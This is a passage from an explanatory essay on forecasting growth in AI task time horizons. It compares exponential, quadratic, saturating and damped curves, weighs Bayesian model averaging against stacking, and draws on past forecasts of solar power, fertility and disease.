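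Ord finds that the law can apply under weaker conditions than this. Suppose a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows how large the risk is. The longer the trend survives, the more likely the risk is to be small, so the trend's expected remaining life grows. The law can still hold if the risk rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially. Spending on training AI systems has been more than doubling every year, so the risk of running out of money could plausibly rise exponentially.

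The answer also depends on which trend the forecaster counts. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, so the current growth rate is only about two years old, and the same formula gives a 50% chance that it will change within two more years. The 22% covers any change of shape, including a speed-up, so the chance of a plateau should be lower.

### Plateaus forecast too early

The best-known premature plateau forecasts are for solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. The 2015 edition projected that annual additions of renewable power would stop growing, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual solar additions fell to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus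 the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 593 gigawatts of solar in 2024.

The IEA made the same kind of error year after year. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each edition raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then held annual additions roughly constant. Constant additions make total capacity grow linearly, so the IEA kept forecasting linear growth for capacity that had been growing exponentially.

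The IEA's main scenario is conditional on governments roughly maintaining their existing policies. Koomey thinks this condition does not justify the flat line. Solar panels have become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so two decades of constant additions would have made them much cheaper and should have increased demand.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who favour a fully renewable energy system, reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 and summarized the results in a 2025 column for pv magazine. The projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but those for solar were persistently too low. Even in the 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario, annual solar additions peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, only slightly above the actual figure for 2024. The 2025 edition's scenarios average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around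 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. They could still be right, but only if annual additions have nearly stopped growing.

The United Nations has made a similar mistake in projecting falling birth rates. In Finland, the number of children per woman fell from 1.86 in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares this with the UN projections of 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017, all of which showed Finnish fertility turning upward. The UN's statistical model builds in a bend by dividing a country's history into a period of high fertility, a decline, and a period of low fertility, so a forecaster has to estimate when the decline will end.

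The UN has also made the opposite error. The Overpopulation Project, a campaign group, notes that fertility in many high-fertility countries, particularly in Africa, has fallen more slowly than the UN modelled. So no single correction, such as always expecting the bend later, would have fixed its projections everywhere.

### Growth that did stop

Airspeed records rose for decades as engineers pushed one kind of engine to its limits and then replaced it with another, but they plateaued at about 3,500 km/h when the last technology reached its limit. Alexander thinks that, before the data bent, a good engineer could have calculated that limit and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next technology.

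Lists of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasters predict plateaus too early or too late. Alexander chose solar power and birth rates because the forecasts had failed. A critic of exponentials could make an equally embarrassing list from housing bubbles and the 1960 population formula. To compare the two kinds of error, we need series chosen without regard to their outcomes.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study of forecasts by language models, includes one such set. It covers 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. For each season, the models received case counts for the first 12 weeks, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast the next 20 weeks. They gave five percentiles instead of a single number, and the score penalized the distance between the whole distribution and the outcome.

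More capable language models forecast outbreaks more accurately two weeks ahead but less accurately 20 weeks ahead. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20, where 1 would mean that the more capable model is always more accurate and −1 that it is always less accurate. More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth but hardly changed their 10th, so the top of their range was far too high when an outbreak ended.

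To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought cases down. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When the series grew linearly before a similar fall, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61. The problem therefore required accelerating growth before the reversal, not just the reversal itself.

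The same pattern appeared in COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. These examples are weaker evidence about how often the problem occurs, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that growth had stopped. Influenza, which usually grows less explosively, did not show the pattern.

Telling models what the numbers measured sometimes helped. Naming the country and the disease reversed the result for COVID-19, so that more capable models did better. For measles, saying that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the more capable models' disadvantage at 20 weeks. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help with COVID-19, and naming the data did not help with hyperinflation. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the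 trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

The study supports using knowledge of the process to predict when growth will end. But measles outbreaks always end within months, so the study can't show that forecasts of AI progress are too aggressive.

### Damped trends

A forecaster who expects growth to slow, but doesn't know when, can use a damped trend. It starts at the current growth rate and reduces that rate by a constant fraction each period, so it needs no inflection date. Applied to the logarithm of the horizon, the number of doublings in year k from now is

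b · φ^k

Here b is the current number of doublings a year and φ is between 0 and 1. All future doublings add up to b·φ/(1 − φ), which is finite, so the horizon has a ceiling.

Damped trends have a good record in forecasting competitions, where researchers test many methods on the same series. In the M3 competition, published in 2000, they were more accurate on average than undamped trends across 3,003 series, most of them from business and economics. This suggests ordinary trends tend to weaken. But the forecasts reached at most six years ahead for annual series and 18 months for monthly ones, and few of the series grew nearly as fast as time horizons.

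The choice of φ matters as much as the choice of curve. At the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, b is 3.3. With φ at 0.8, the horizon grows from 27 hours to one month in about a year, only a couple of months later than on the exponential. It levels off at roughly 140 work-years. With φ at 0.5, the horizon takes more than two years to reach one month and never passes 270 hours.

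## Forecasting with several curves at once

A forecaster who can't rule out any of these curves doesn't have to pick one. The alternative is to give each curve a weight, work out the chance of reaching a milestone under each, and add up those chances in proportion to the weights:

P(milestone by date t) = w₁·P₁(t) + w₂·P₂(t) + …

A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right can take a weighted average of their forecasts: P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … The weights w sum to 1, and P₁(t) is the chance that the AI capability being forecast arrives by date t if the first curve is right. The AI 2027 timelines model combined curves this way by using an exponential path in some simulations and a superexponential one in others.

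Combining the curves' probability distributions gives a different result from averaging their predicted dates. If two equally likely curves give 2028 and 2032, the average is 2030, which neither curve predicts. The combined distribution puts half the probability near each date.

### Choosing the weights

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) treats a curve's weight as the probability that the curve is the true one. It starts from a prior weight and multiplies it by the curve's marginal likelihood, which is the probability the curve gave to the observed data, averaged over the prior for its parameters:

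new weight = prior weight · marginal likelihood / (sum of this product over all curves)

If every curve has the same marginal likelihood, the new weights equal the prior ones, and small differences in marginal likelihood change the weights only a little. Suppose there are two curves, and the data are 1.5 times as probable under the first as under the second. A forecaster who gave the first curve 50% beforehand should now give it 60%, and one who gave it 10% should now give it 14%. METR's data leave forecasters in roughly this position, so their weights mostly reflect what they believed before they saw the data.

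A popular shortcut for weighting curves replaces the marginal likelihood with the exponential of the leave-one-out score. A six-point gap, like the one among Moss's four shapes, then gives the better of two curves nearly all the weight, which can hide uncertainty about which curve is better. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) correct the shortcut by estimating how much the score would vary by chance, which pulls the weights away from 0 and 1.

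The marginal likelihood can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data constrain a parameter to between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 hardly affects the estimate but lowers the model's marginal likelihood about tenfold. A quadratic has a parameter of this kind for its bend, and an exponential doesn't, so widening the prior on the bend by the same factor could cut the quadratic's weight from 50% to 9% without changing its forecast.

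Stacking chooses weights by predictive accuracy instead. It looks for the mix of curves that would have best predicted results left out of the fits, by maximizing the sum over all results i of

ln(w₁·p₁(i) + w₂·p₂(i) + …)

where p₁(i) is the probability that the first curve gives to result i after a fit to the others. Stacking needs no prior weights. But if the curves give nearly the same probabilities to past results, almost any weights score equally well, and noise decides between them. Korenblit's 64% for a broken line, which came from stacking, is weak evidence for this reason.

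BMA and stacking differ most when every candidate is wrong. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and gave both methods eight candidates, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulated, BMA moved all its weight to the candidate at 3. Stacking kept a mixture and predicted new data better, except in very small samples. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking when a language model writes the candidates, because the true model is unlikely to be among them.

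Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because they depend on which models the forecaster lists. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking and Posterior* (2024) notes that BMA software typically starts from a non-informative prior over the models. When Yao and colleagues added a second copy of one candidate, BMA doubled that candidate's weight, while the copy had no effect on stacking. Moss's quadratic and power law are nearly copies, since both bend gently upward and reach a one-month horizon within two months of each other, so listing both counts acceleration twice.

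### A one-month horizon under two sets of weights

Moss's average dates for a one-month horizon were September 2028 for the exponential, November 2027 for the quadratic and January 2028 for the power law, while the saturating curve almost never reached it. The probabilities in the table below assume a bell-shaped distribution centered on each curve's average date, with a spread that matches the published 95% interval. The saturating curve's probability is set to zero. One forecaster gives each curve a weight of 25%. The other gives 50% to the exponential, 10% each to the quadratic and the power law, and 30% to the saturating curve.

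| One-month horizon by | Exponential | Quadratic | Power law | Saturating | Equal weights | 50/10/10/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.3% | 61% | 45% | 0% | 26% | 11% |
| Mid-2028 | 21% | 91% | 82% | 0% | 48% | 28% |
| End of 2028 | 80% | 99% | 97% | 0% | 69% | 60% |
| End of 2029 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 70% |

Neither forecaster can give a mean date, because a mean multiplies each possible date by its probability, and "never" has no date. Substituting a distant year doesn't help, because the mean then depends on the year chosen. With equal weights, counting "never" as 2100 gives a mean of 2046, and counting it as 2200 gives 2071. Any positive weight on a plateau below the milestone causes this problem.

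The median still exists as long as the chance that the milestone never arrives is below one half. It is July 2028 with equal weights and October 2028 with the other set. Forecasters can also report the chance of arrival by particular dates, as in the table. Or they can report the mean date assuming the milestone arrives, provided they also state the chance that it doesn't.

Moss could give a mean date in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* because the example left out the saturating curve. Moss weighted the quadratic and the power law equally to estimate when AI would reach a 125-year horizon at 80% reliability. The mean was about April 2031 for a task picked at random and June 2030 for a task of average difficulty.

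Forecasters should update their weights as dates pass. Suppose a forecaster starts with 25% on each curve. If AI hasn't reached a one-month horizon by the end of 2028, the weight on the saturating curve should rise to 81%. If AI reaches that horizon by the end of 2027, the weight on the exponential should fall to less than 1%.

Moss's data end in December 2025, so the table is an illustration, not a current forecast. An exponential that starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and uses the latest doubling time reaches one month around September 2027, earlier than the average date on any of Moss's curves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a straight line through a different measure of capability and gets a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. With a doubling time of about five months, its central forecast passes one month near the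 end of 2027. Both forecasts are exponential, but their dates are closer to those of Moss's quadratic than to those of Moss's exponential, so the choice of data can move the date as much as the choice of curve.

### Early and late tails

A curve with little weight can still determine one end of the forecast. Suppose the horizon starts at 27 hours and first doubles in 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which makes the curve hyperbolic, the horizon reaches 125 work-years in February 2029. If the doubling time stays constant, it reaches that level in November 2030, and if the horizon plateaus below that level, it never does.

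Suppose a forecaster gives the hyperbola a 10% probability, the exponential 70% and the logistic curve 20%. The chance of arrival reaches 5% in February 2029, entirely because of the hyperbola. It reaches 50% in November 2030, because of the exponential. It never reaches 90%, because the logistic curve levels off too low for arrival.

Dropping the hyperbola and giving its weight to the exponential would not change the median but would delay the 5% date by 21 months. The hyperbola's weight therefore matters most to someone preparing for an early arrival, while someone planning an investment that pays off only if AI keeps improving should care most about the plateau's weight. With error margins around each curve, the percentiles would shift more smoothly, but the extreme percentiles would still depend on the curves with the least weight.

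### Whether combining beats choosing

Research on how new technologies spread offers the closest test of forecasting with several curves. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth curves from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when their inflection points occur. In simulated data, the right class was easier to identify than the best curve. Combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than forecasts from the individual curves in them.

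Meade points out in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications* that the curve that fits best doesn't necessarily forecast best. Meade and Islam's method keeps the curves that fit well and give stable forecasts one step ahead, then combines them. Their later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), concluded that no single curve is best for every process and that simpler curves tend to forecast better.

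Results from forecasting competitions also support combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a simple average beat the individual methods in the first M-competition, which used 1,001 series. In the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall for point forecasts.

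Elaborate weights usually do no better than equal ones, because forecasters have to estimate them from limited data and the errors can cancel the benefit. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two combinations of the same forecasts differ meaningfully only if their weights are very different, since uncertainty in the underlying models can be much larger than the effect of the weights. It therefore makes little sense to argue over whether to give a curve 20% or 25%.

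Another approach combines a part of each method. In *On the combination of exponential smoothing and diffusion forecasts*, Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2011) took the ceiling from an S-curve and used a damped trend to forecast the path towards it. For broadband subscriptions in the OECD countries and the United States, the combined forecast had a smaller average percentage error than the S-curve alone in all 20 comparisons, from 6 to 30 months ahead. But the comparisons overlap heavily, and broadband growth had already passed its inflection point, so the S-curves could estimate a realistic ceiling.

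This evidence supports combining curves in general, but it covers few cases like AI time horizons, where one candidate curve goes to infinity and another levels off. Wang and colleagues also warn that combining helps little when the forecasts rely on the same information. Errors cancel when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but curves fitted to the same METR series share its errors. If the latest horizon estimates are too long, every curve will tend to reach its milestones too early.

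### Opinion presented as evidence

A combined forecast can look more scientific than it is. Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, said it was unreasonable to put more than 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's horizons. A member of the team behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast mostly agreed with Hilton about how much the historical data show, but said the team had given the superexponential and exponential curves equal weight.

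Disagreement over how likely each curve is can change a forecast a lot. If Moss's exponential and quadratic are the only curves considered, giving the quadratic a 5% probability leads to a 3% chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, and giving it 50% leads to a 30% chance. A reader who sees only one of these forecasts can't tell how much it depends on the forecaster's opinion of the quadratic.

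Past technologies could supply some of the missing evidence. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, used 120 historical growth series to choose the shape of an S-curve in advance. Its 90% interval for solar output in 2050 still ran from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year. The cleaned data set includes only series that cover a complete S-curve, so it can show how growth levels off but not how likely a technology is to level off soon.

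The true curve may not be among the candidates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about four times as long as predicted by either the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues or an exponential fitted to the same models, so any weighted average of the two would also have been far too low. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace after the recent burst, but none of Moss's four shapes can slow down and then continue at a steady lower rate.

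A forecaster can set aside some weight for curves nobody has thought of. With 20% set aside and the rest divided equally among Moss's four shapes, the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 is between 55% and 75%, depending on what the unknown curve does. This range reflects the uncertainty better than the 69% from the four shapes alone, though the 20% is itself an opinion. The range also doesn't account for problems with the measure. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration, so even a correct forecast of the horizon could mislead about real work.

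### Showing each curve's forecast separately

Publishing a separate forecast for each curve lets readers apply their own weights and makes the forecasts easier to test. If AI hasn't reached a one-month time horizon by mid-2029, Moss's exponential forecast has clearly failed, but a combined forecast that gave the plateau a 25% chance may still have been reasonable, because it allowed for that outcome.

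Separate forecasts are also useful for planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimizing for a single estimate. It notes that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely those contingencies are. It also recommends setting triggers for revising plans, such as AI independently completing software projects of several weeks. But anyone who has to divide a fixed budget between scenarios still needs weights, so it is most useful to publish the separate forecasts, the weights and the combined result.

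The choice of curve may not matter for near-term forecasts. The three curves in the table start at 27 hours, each with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Months from the start | Logistic | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 230 hours | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 18 | 490 hours | 860 hours | 2,600 hours |
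| 24 | 760 hours | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |

For about a year, the curves stay within a factor of two of one another, which is METR's usual measurement error. All three reach one month of work after 9 to 10 months. By 18 months the highest is five times the lowest, and by two years it is almost 50 times the lowest.

In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) compared forecasting methods on 25 data series for technologies going out of use. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three data points matched or beat S-curves, averages of similar series and a panel of managers.

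The curves agree for a year only if they start from the same level and growth rate and any ceiling is well above the current level. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the logistic would be at about 90 hours after a year, roughly a third of the exponential's value, and would never reach one month.
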